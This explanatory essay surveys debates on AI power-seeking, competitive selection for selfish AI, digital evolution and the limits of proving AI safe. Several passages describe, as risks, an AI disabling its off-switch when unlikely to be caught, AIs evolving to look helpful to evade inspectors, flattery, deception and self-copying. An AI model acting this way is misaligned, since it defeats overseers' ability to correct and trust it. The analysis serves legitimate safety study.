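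Turner and colleagues also concede that their method weights every shuffle equally, whereas designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power, since the theorems cover only optimal agents in finite worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to behaviour that machines learn.

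### Whether agents will pursue what would help them

Thorstad also objects that the convergence thesis conflates two claims. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents will therefore pursue it. The case for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that they will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

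He thinks Turner and colleagues' theorem does little to fill the gap. An agent has more power in their sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. He might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with them reversed. An AGI that learned its values from reasonably good training might be equally unlikely to end up with the reverse of what its makers intended.

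A defender can answer that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has the right values, and that the worry is whether an AGI would have them. Engineers have seen training go wrong. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems with small faults. Almost any machine will be misaligned to some degree, but a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, is no threat to anyone. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent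 would do while pursuing a goal.

The goal also affects how large a fault must be to become dangerous. Suppose an AGI counts taking control away from people as a loss of 1,000 and each extra unit of electricity as a gain of 1. It has no reason to take control if doing so would never yield more than 500 extra units, but it has a strong reason if doing so could yield a million, even though it still counts the loss as 1,000. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and sees no good argument that developers would build systems with it. Instructing a system to produce as much of something as possible is a simple way to create this misalignment, unless the system also learns limits that no amount of output can outweigh.

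Dmitri Gallow tested the convergence thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep later choices open, but he found no similar tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. But random desires are a severe test, because they include desires for every pointless arrangement of the world. Companies are likely to build machines that make money or electricity, and resources help with both.

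In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may not predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Control of a dam is more useful to an agent that wants to generate electricity, while control of a newspaper is more useful to one that wants to spread an idea. An agent close to absolute power wouldn't have to choose between them, so Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining complete or nearly complete control.

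### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could escape human control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to question one's own goals, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue given goals. Instrumental intelligence alone might never make a machine capable enough to take control, and a machine with general intelligence might reconsider whether paperclips were worth making.

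One reply is that outwitting people mostly requires prediction and planning across many subjects, which is wide-ranging instrumental intelligence. A machine that expected people to change its goal would have to think about that goal, but it could do so without abandoning it, as a general can think about why his country is at war without changing sides. If it did reconsider its goal, it might, as Dung argues, judge any change by the goal it already had.

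But a chess program also has great instrumental skill, and it can't stop anyone from unplugging it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon are right that a definition of intelligence can't show whether much broader planning ability could develop without the ability to revise goals. That depends on how engineers build the machines and how the machines learn. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

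### An endless search

Heylighen thinks that a machine devoted to a single goal would never work out how to achieve it. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn. Over 60 turns, that makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, and it is difficult to decide which of them are relevant. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

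In Heylighen's account, animals cope with it because their many values direct their attention to what matters, and LLMs cope by predicting the next few plausible words. A machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have neither kind of guidance. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and every living person. It would also have to consider how its remedies affected one another, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites would lead to more rust. He concludes that such a machine is astronomically unlikely ever to become capable of exterminating humanity.

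These numbers rule out perfect planning, but not good planning. No chess program examines 10⁸⁸ sequences, yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997 by concentrating on likely moves and estimating which positions were good. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned to make such estimates by playing against itself, with the results as its only reward. So a single final goal can produce the kind of guidance that Heylighen thinks a single-minded machine would lack, at least in a game with fixed rules.

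Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb keep the search manageable, but says they tend to work only for particular types of problem. Seeking power may be an exception. A colonel staging a coup wins over the army, arrests the president and seizes the television station without first listing everything that could go wrong, because these steps help against most kinds of opposition. People likewise save money without knowing what they will need it for. An agent that can't foresee its obstacles has even more reason to gather resources that are useful against many of them.

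Turner and colleagues also consider agents that know too little to find the best plan, and measure such an agent's power by the best plan it can find. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could in theory choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. An agent with limited knowledge gains power by learning to plan better as well as by moving to a better position.

Heylighen's objection counts against stories in which a machine foresees everything and never fails. A machine that relied on rules of thumb would make mistakes, and its attempt to take control might fail, as many coups do, but even a failed coup can kill a lot of people.

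He might also reply that rules of thumb come with values. Most colonels never attempt a coup, partly because they have other loyalties, and an LLM that learned strategy from human writing might learn such loyalties too. That is a better reason for hope than the size of the search, but it applies only if the loyalties survive further training.

### How strong the reason is

An agent with a lasting goal usually has some reason to gain power, but other considerations may outweigh it. An AGI told to generate as much electricity as possible forever would have a use for every river it could get, but one told to generate a fixed amount by Friday would have little use for a second river. An AGI that cared only that somebody generated the electricity might not object to being shut down if it expected a better machine to replace it. To resist shutdown, an agent also has to foresee that people might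 stop it and that it could prevent them.

Whether an AGI resists being switched off also depends on its opportunities. Suppose it expects a 2 per cent chance that officials will switch it off before it finishes its work, so cooperating gives it a 98 per cent chance of success. If it tried to disable the switch, there would be a 10 per cent chance that the officials would catch it and shut it down, which would lower its chance of success to 90 per cent, so it cooperates. A more capable AGI with the same goal might run only a 1 per cent risk of getting caught. Disabling the switch would then give it a 99 per cent chance of success, so it would do so unless it also cared about obeying the officials.

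## Whether competition will breed selfish AI

An AGI with a goal such as producing electricity may have a reason to seek power, but it won't act on that reason if it cares enough about people or the law. Hendrycks argues that competition will weed out the systems that care, because even if some developers build considerate machines, others will build more ruthless ones that outperform them and end up with most of the influence.

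### From competition to selfishness

His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, pass features on to later systems, and differ in how widely they spread.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces largely decides which systems spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
4. The processes that sometimes make animals altruistic won't make AIs altruistic towards people.
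5. Therefore the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates the second step with a story about a company that begins by checking everything its AI produces. After months without a mistake, it checks less, because checking is slow and costs money. It then gives the AI larger and vaguer tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind.

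One company in the story tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its AI not to get caught. Suppose an illegal deal would earn 8, with a 1 in 20 chance of a fine of 100. The expected fine is 5, so the less scrupulous AI makes the deal and gains 3 on average, while the law-abiding AI gains nothing. Other companies see the better results and copy that AI's design, even if none of them wants a selfish one. But a fine of 200 would make the deal unprofitable on average, so what competition favours depends partly on the law and on how well officials enforce it.

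Hendrycks also expects AIs to last longer if they are hard to remove, for example because a power grid has come to depend on them. As AIs take over designing their successors, a generation might last minutes instead of decades. He describes a happier scenario that he thinks is highly improbable, in which one trustworthy company dominates the market and shapes nearly all advanced AI as its researchers intend.

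The computer scientist Anthony Berglas argued in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, an essay he first circulated in 2008, that whatever goals people give to AIs, the AIs that remain after a long competition will be those that are good at continuing to exist, so existence itself becomes the goal. The surviving AIs will almost by definition be good at surviving, but the claim that they will want to survive is less convincing. Wheat wants nothing, yet it has been extremely good at continuing to exist because farmers plant it every year. An AI could also persist because people find it useful and keep copying it.

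### Whether helping people could pay

Hendrycks's fourth step would fail if helping people helped an AI to spread. Kinship might make copies of one AI generous only to one another, but reciprocity could lead AIs to help people for as long as they need them.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when competition would favour AIs that help people. Helping people uses resources that an AI could have used to copy itself. If everyone shares the benefits, rival AIs that don't help gain just as much, and the helpful ones lose ground. But copies of one AI run on the same software and often in the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all. If people then restore the helpful copies first, helping acts as insurance against such a failure.

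As an extreme example with invented numbers, suppose such a failure happens in one round out of ten. In the other nine rounds, each selfish copy leaves two copies and each helpful copy leaves none, because it has spent everything on people. After a failure, people restore only the helpful copies, replacing each one with two. A family of AIs with no helpful members dies out at the first failure. A family with 1 per cent helpful members grows by about 25 per cent a round over the long run, and one with 10 per cent grows by about 44 per cent. If half its members are helpful, it doesn't grow at all. Selection here favours some helpfulness, but in only one copy in ten, and none of the AIs has to care about people.

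Lo and Zhao find that this works only if people can tell helpful AIs from selfish ones accurately enough and the AIs still need human help to recover. Once AIs can repair themselves, they have less reason to help people, as Butler's machines would. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes time and each person can benefit while leaving it to others. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for people to survive.

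The model contains no data on real AI systems, but it shows that Hendrycks's fourth step isn't inevitable. It also suggests that he could still be right about very capable AIs, because they would need less help.

### Programs left to evolve

Biologists and computer scientists have watched natural selection act on software for decades. The best-known example is Tierra, a virtual computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990 and describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He placed one program, 80 instructions long, in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. The program only copied itself. The virtual processor made occasional errors, so some copies differed, and the programs competed for memory and processor time.

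Parasites soon appeared, though Ray had not written any. These programs used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of their own. Then came programs that were immune to the parasites, followed by parasites that got round the immunity. Later programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded.

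None of these programs was intelligent or wanted anything. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives a similar example from nature, the rabies virus, which can manipulate a mammal despite being simple. But only copying counted in Tierra, while a company that sells AI also cares whether its customers are satisfied. Selection may therefore work very differently in a market than it did in Tierra, where nobody chose which programs survived.

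As a precaution, Ray ran his programs only on the virtual computer, so the real machine handled them only as data. He thought it unwise to let programs evolve in the code of real computers, where they might become very hard to eradicate. He also thought they might not evolve much there, because almost any random change to ordinary code breaks it. This fragility offers less protection against an AI that can write software, because the AI can make changes that are likely to work.

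Unwanted traits can evolve even when a researcher controls which programs reproduce. Rainey (2023) finds it concerning that such simple programs can get around researchers' limits, and cites the work of Charles Ofria, who helped create another platform, Avida. Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

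This worked for a while, but then the organisms began to speed up again. They had evolved not to copy themselves when given the inputs used in the test, so they looked harmless there and copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the test to give the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms then evolved that worked faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass by luck. The organisms didn't know about the test, but it had selected for whatever could pass it. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring how fast each line of organisms copied itself during normal running.

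### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think much follows from this. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. In a strongly Darwinian population, offspring inherit their parents' traits accurately but with occasional small errors, and most small changes have small effects. Success also depends on an individual's own traits more than on luck. Rabbits fit this description well, but empires compete and grow without having offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

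AI development differs from the rabbit example in several ways. Computers copy software almost perfectly, so it isn't clear where new variants would come from unless designers made them. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so a new model can draw on dozens of earlier ones. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers make a change because they expect it to have a certain effect, while mutations occur without any purpose.

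Borrowing mixes ancestry, which makes a family tree harder to draw, but it doesn't stop selection from producing something harmful. Bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

Foresight is a better reply to Hendrycks, because engineers who notice that a design cheats its users can drop it before anyone buys it. But they may not notice, since they often can't predict how a change in training will affect an LLM. Boudry concedes that AI development may be returning to an older kind of engineering, in which people choose what works without fully understanding why. Boudry and Friederich also say that self-improving AIs might supply the foresight instead. That would make the process less Darwinian, but it would make people safer only if what the AIs planned was good for people.

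### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich think AI evolution looks more like domestication, in which people decide which variants reproduce. Breeders made dogs friendlier by breeding gentle dogs. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that a dog that attacks someone usually doesn't get to breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam freely and choose their own mates.

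On this view, fierce competition doesn't have to produce aggressive animals. Spaniel breeders compete hard to win at dog shows, but an aggressive spaniel won't win. If companies, regulators and customers all want helpful and obedient AI systems, then competition should produce them. Boudry and Friederich look for similar lessons in nuclear energy and aviation, which are also risky technologies. Airlines compete for passengers, who avoid airlines whose planes crash.

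The airline comparison works less well when AI harms someone other than the customer. A company may be happy with an AI that drives a hard bargain or hides pollution from inspectors. Breeders have also produced guard dogs and fighting dogs, so domestication gives some reason to expect an obedient AGI, but not a benevolent one. An army, for example, may want an AI that attacks on command.

Hendrycks could still call an obedient AI selfish in the biological sense, because obedience helps it spread. Boudry and Friederich think this use of the word is harmless but misleading. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares it to saying that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. The genes do spread because people like fluffy dogs, but that is no reason to think poodles are trying to take over.

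### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), argued that AI could escape this kind of control. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with AI researcher Luc Steels. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people decide which AIs reproduce. In their ecosystem scenario, the AIs compete in an open environment, as in Tierra, and nobody decides which ones reproduce. They think such systems could become dangerous well before AGI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's post, agrees that human-level intelligence is a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

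Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with dogs is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which have little to do with whether people can control the animal. Developers breed AIs for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess doesn't help a program deceive an engineer or break into a computer. Developers now train AI agents to write software and persuade customers, and these skills could help an AI escape control if it had a reason to. The objection is a good argument that AIs will become more able to escape, but it doesn't show that they will try.

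The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses an LLM to make a new version, tests that version on programming problems and keeps it if it is good or interesting enough. Müller and colleagues think this kind of open-ended search is getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems, which largely decide which agents have descendants. He is right that people still control reproduction, but the LLM now produces the variation.

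Variation of this kind could make AI evolve much faster than animals. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms, but an AI can pass on what it has learned, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that an LLM might work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them.

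Suppose one agent in a million has a useful new trait and leaves 10 per cent more copies each round than the others. Natural selection alone would take 145 rounds to spread the trait to half the population. If the agent could send what it had learned to all the others, the trait might spread in one round.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these processes mathematically. Natural selection can be extremely slow when the best behaviour starts out rare. Learning that passes to the next generation removes this delay if the learning is good enough, and agents that generate and test several variants of themselves improve faster still. But if they test the variants against the wrong standard, generating more of them only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their test scores keep improving.

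Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Some companies publish the weights of their models (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify them. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners domesticated crops and dogs without a central breeding programme. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single dominant type of AI. That may be true, but they are more likely to produce at least one dangerous type, which may be enough to cause serious harm.

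Some cases fall between breeding and blind selection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who choose AI assistants and give them general instructions. A user sometimes compares results with another user picked at random, and is more likely to copy that user's choices if they led to better results. Each user chooses an assistant on purpose, but nobody plans which type will become common. If the assistants that get the best results for their users also harm everyone else, this copying could spread the harm even if nobody intends it.

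### What selection for pleasing people produces

Breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who breed programs. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to move about. Some evolved tall bodies that fell over and somersaulted, because falling covered ground without walking. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably this kind of gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

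AI companies hope to select for helpfulness, but they can more easily measure whether people like an answer or keep using the product. These measures often track helpfulness, since people like accurate answers and dislike rude ones. When they don't, selection can favour flattery. If users preferred a flattering version of a chatbot to an honest one in 11 comparisons out of 21, and the developers copied each version in proportion to its wins, the flattering version would leave 10 per cent more copies, even though users would hardly notice so small a preference.

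In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model a few days after releasing it, because the model praised almost anything users said. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The episode supports both sides of the argument. Selecting for what users liked had produced a trait that nobody wanted, but OpenAI noticed and removed it, as Boudry would expect a breeder to do.

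They could remove it because it was easy to see. A rare fault is much harder to find. If an AI does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks and its developers test it on 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will see nothing wrong.

A fault might also stay hidden because selection favours hiding it, as it did in Ofria's experiment. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution suggests that severe punishment can make this worse when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose three types of AI compete, and their success depends on how much they gain before any penalty and how often inspectors penalise them:

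| Type of AI | Gain before penalties | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Openly selfish | 10 | 50% |
| Honestly helpful | 8 | 10% |
| Skilled at looking helpful | 7 | 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the effect could arise. With a penalty of 2, the openly selfish type does best. With a penalty of 10, the honestly helpful type does best, scoring 7 on average, compared with 6.8 for the type skilled at looking helpful and 5 for the selfish type. With a penalty of 20, the type skilled at looking helpful does best, because inspectors' mistakes hurt it least. The honestly helpful type does best only if the penalty is between 5 and 12.5. Better inspections would widen that range, so improving them may be more useful than increasing the penalty.

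Selecting AI that pleases people can produce docility, flattery or well-hidden faults, depending on what the people choosing can see. Companies have a strong reason to remove faults that annoy customers but less reason to remove faults that customers enjoy, and they can't deliberately remove a fault they haven't found.

### Selection under imperfect control

Suppose inspectors can recognise and delete at least some selfish AIs. In a hypothetical example, one agent in a hundred carries a selfish variant that leaves 10 per cent more copies each round than ordinary agents do. If nobody interferes, the variant exceeds half the population in round 49, as in the earlier example of natural selection.

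Every 100 selfish agents become 110 in the next round. If inspectors delete 10 of those 110, or 1 in 11, the number of selfish agents stays at 100. If they delete a larger share, the number falls.

| Share of selfish copies deleted each round | Change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | +10% | Passes half in round 49 |
| 5% | +4.5% | Passes half in round 105 |
| 1 in 11 | 0 | Stays at 1% |
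| 10% | −1% | Halves in about 69 rounds |
| 20% | −12% | Halves in about 5 rounds |

Inspectors can stop the selfish variant from spreading without catching most selfish agents, because its advantage is small. But they must delete selfish agents at a higher rate than ordinary ones. If they mistakenly delete 5 per cent of ordinary agents, they must delete about 14 per cent of selfish ones.

The selfish agents may also change. Suppose inspectors delete 10 per cent of them each round, so the variant is slowly dying out. But one selfish agent in a hundred has a further trait that makes it harder to recognise, so inspectors delete only 5 per cent of this type each round. By round 50, the total share of selfish agents has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, and the inspections seem to be working. By round 100, the share has risen to about 1.2 per cent, and most of the selfish agents are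 the new type, which exceeds half the whole population in round 210.

Müller and colleagues expect competition to make evolvable AI selfish. They argue that any imperfect attempt to stop AIs from reproducing would select for the ability to escape, just as antibiotics kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that people need complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

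Imperfect control can still work, though. Resistance often reduces how many copies an agent can make, and if the new type left only 4 per cent more copies than ordinary agents, deleting 5 per cent of it each round would be enough to make it shrink. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, partly because no strain evolved that could evade the vaccine and the virus had no animal hosts. An AI that could redesign itself and hide on millions of computers would be much harder to get rid of.

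### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if superintelligent AIs reproduced without human supervision. They compare such AIs to farm animals that have gone feral, and think the AIs would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately.

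A reader commented under his post that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred to be friendly, and they keep some of that friendliness. Feral AIs might keep some of the docility their makers gave them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive in the wild, but that many domesticated species have returned to it. Inherited docility would protect people only until selection removed it, which might not take long if generations lasted minutes.

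Boudry doesn't think feral AIs would end the world. Security experts have been fighting computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects people to use docile AIs to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

This is reassuring only if feral AIs would depend on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, but one that lives on many species can wipe out one of them and survive. The chytrid fungus has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians since the 1970s, partly because it can live on other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later take resources that people need. People have some protection while AIs still need them to run power stations and make computer chips. Boudry himself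 notes that humans, a clever species with new weapons, helped to exterminate many large animals during the last ice age. He thinks AI would be different because feral AIs would face competition from tame ones, but that depends on the tame ones being at least nearly as capable and staying tame.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry agreed that AI evolving without control would be a serious threat, but argued that Müller and colleagues had exaggerated how close it was. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) began with the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against grave dangers before they have proof. Most of the reply, and Boudry's response to it in *What Does AI Want?*, dealt with biology.

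Müller and colleagues stood by their claim that even careful breeding could go wrong. As AIs become more complicated, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry accepts that this is risky, but says dog breeders worked in the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Dog breeders' mistakes did less harm, though. A dog with a rare fault might bite one person, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of an AI, all with the same fault.

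Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that deceives people could gain power over them, use that power to obtain new abilities, and eventually reproduce on its own. Their argument applies whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry again replies that fooling a user does not benefit a model's future copies.

That is not always true, because when developers use customers' ratings to train the next model, an answer that fools customers into rating it highly can affect how that model behaves. Boudry also argues that deception makes a model less likely to spread, since companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. This is a fair point about deception that companies detect, but Ofria also deleted every fast-copying organism that his test detected.

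In discussing how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without anyone explicitly asking them to, though they admit that this ability did not come from evolution. These experiments weaken any assurance that AIs can't reproduce without human help, but a single act of copying doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

The last disagreement was about COVID-19. In April, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had long evolved in wild animals, whereas people had controlled AI from the beginning. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that governments could have made this less likely with stricter rules. Boudry doubts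 that anyone knew all the possible routes. His original objection is still a good reason not to expect present AIs to be as well adapted to spreading as a virus, although an AI that can improve itself by design wouldn't need millions of years to catch up.

Both sides support a ban on releasing AIs that copy themselves. To enforce one, regulators would need to know when an AI system had become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, propose checking for five properties:

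- The system can make or start new copies of itself without human help.
- Its copies keep changes to such things as its instructions, memory, tools or code.
- It has ways of producing new variants, for example by rewriting its own code.
- Something makes certain variants spread more than others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

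One proposal is for developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry, as breeders do with pedigrees, and to prevent agents from renting computers or releasing themselves without supervision. The proposal cites a recent agent that improves its own instructions, skills and memory while it works, so it already has some of the properties an agent would need to go feral, or survive outside human control. It would be much closer to that if it could also pay for a server and start a copy of itself there.

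## Arguments that benevolence cannot be guaranteed

Limits on copying might stop a dangerous AI from spreading, but many people want to know before anyone switches on an AGI that it will treat them well. Critics say nobody can guarantee this, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some people who argue that benevolence cannot be guaranteed mean that intelligence doesn't make a machine good, as the orthogonality thesis holds. Others mean that nobody can write down everything that good treatment of people requires, which Yudkowsky illustrated with his molecular smileys. Still others mean that nobody can prove in advance how a machine will behave, even with a perfect standard to judge it by. For example, if officials put an AGI in charge of dams, it might not care about farmers. If it followed rules instead, the officials might have left out a rule about drinking water. Even if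 the rules were complete and the AGI had followed them for ten years, the officials might have no proof that it would follow them tomorrow.

Building a kind AGI is a separate problem from proving that it is kind, and a developer could do the first without being able to do the second. More mathematical work has gone into the question of proof, but people often draw the wrong conclusion from the answer.

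### Why no program can check every program

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether running it would harm anyone. Suppose one could. A saboteur could then write a dam-control program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code. The program opens the floodgates if the checker reports that it is harmless and switches itself off if the checker reports that it is harmful, so the checker is wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction.

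*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a calculation will ever finish. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every calculation. The paper then considers a program that runs some calculation and harms people if the calculation finishes. Telling whether such a program is harmful would mean telling whether its calculation finishes, so no program can do that in every case either. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and flood a town if it found one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this program would ever flood the town.

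Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't. If "never gives a harmful output" is such a property, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made related arguments about whether people could control or monitor an advanced AI.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers what a program computes but not how it computes it. Two programs may give the same answers even if one takes a second and the other a year, and Fox doubts that anyone would call the slow one intelligent. A program could also write a secret in its memory, where a spy might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. He concludes that nobody has yet proved intelligence or secure containment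 to be undecidable, though he suspects containment is. His objection doesn't apply to the programs that open the floodgates, because they do harm through their outputs.

### Building machines that people can check

A checker could still be useful if it returned "safe" only when it had a proof and "unknown" otherwise. It would reject many harmless programs, but people could choose to run only the ones it had cleared.

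Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe, joined in ways that keep the proofs valid. They also want the system to be certain to stop. If its input also has a fixed length, engineers could in principle try every input and inspect every output, but in practice there are far too many inputs. A message of 125 characters takes up about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10³⁰¹ different messages.

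Their more practical proposal is a filter. A separate program, which they call a judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. At the dam, a judge could block every command to release more than a fixed amount of water, however strange the AI that issued it.

Agents make this harder because they run in a loop. A judge might approve each of a thousand small releases that together flood the town. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps an agent can take, or subtract a penalty that grows until it outweighs any possible reward. They compare this to mortality. If an AGI could earn a reward of at most 100 for generating electricity, and the penalty started at 1 and doubled every day, the penalty would exceed the reward after a week. A limit on steps seems safer because it works whatever the AGI's goals are, but it would also have to cover any programs the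 AGI started.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions like these suit a superintelligence. They think a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. But an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still stop each one after an hour. A more serious drawback is that restrictions make a machine less useful. For example, a judge that blocks large releases would also block one needed to save the dam from collapse.

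Melo and colleagues admit that a system that always stops may still be misaligned. The judge needs a correct standard of harm, because it would enforce a bad one just as reliably.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from undecidability that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, and propose letting many different AIs keep one another in check. They staged ten ethical debates among language models, with some participants arguing for extreme or contrarian views. The open models changed their opinions much more often than the proprietary ones, and the researchers take this variety as a sign of resilience. But the experiment measured opinions, not harm, and a contrarian who can talk a model out of a bad opinion may be able to talk it out of a good one just as easily. Undecidability also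 applies to the group as much as to its members, because a group of programs is itself a larger program.

### Proofs about rivers and people

A proof that software obeys a limit is different from a proof that nobody will drown. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs of the second kind for powerful AI. The group includes Russell, Bengio and Omohundro. They think developers should have to provide evidence of safety at least as strong as regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Their approach has three parts:

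- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the risk, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the dams, the world model would describe rainfall, the river and the gates. The specification might require the yearly chance of flooding the town to stay below one in a million, and no plan would take effect until the verifier had proved that it met this limit. The method would guarantee safety but not benevolence, because it checks the AGI's plans and not its motives. A hostile AGI could pass if its plans were harmless.

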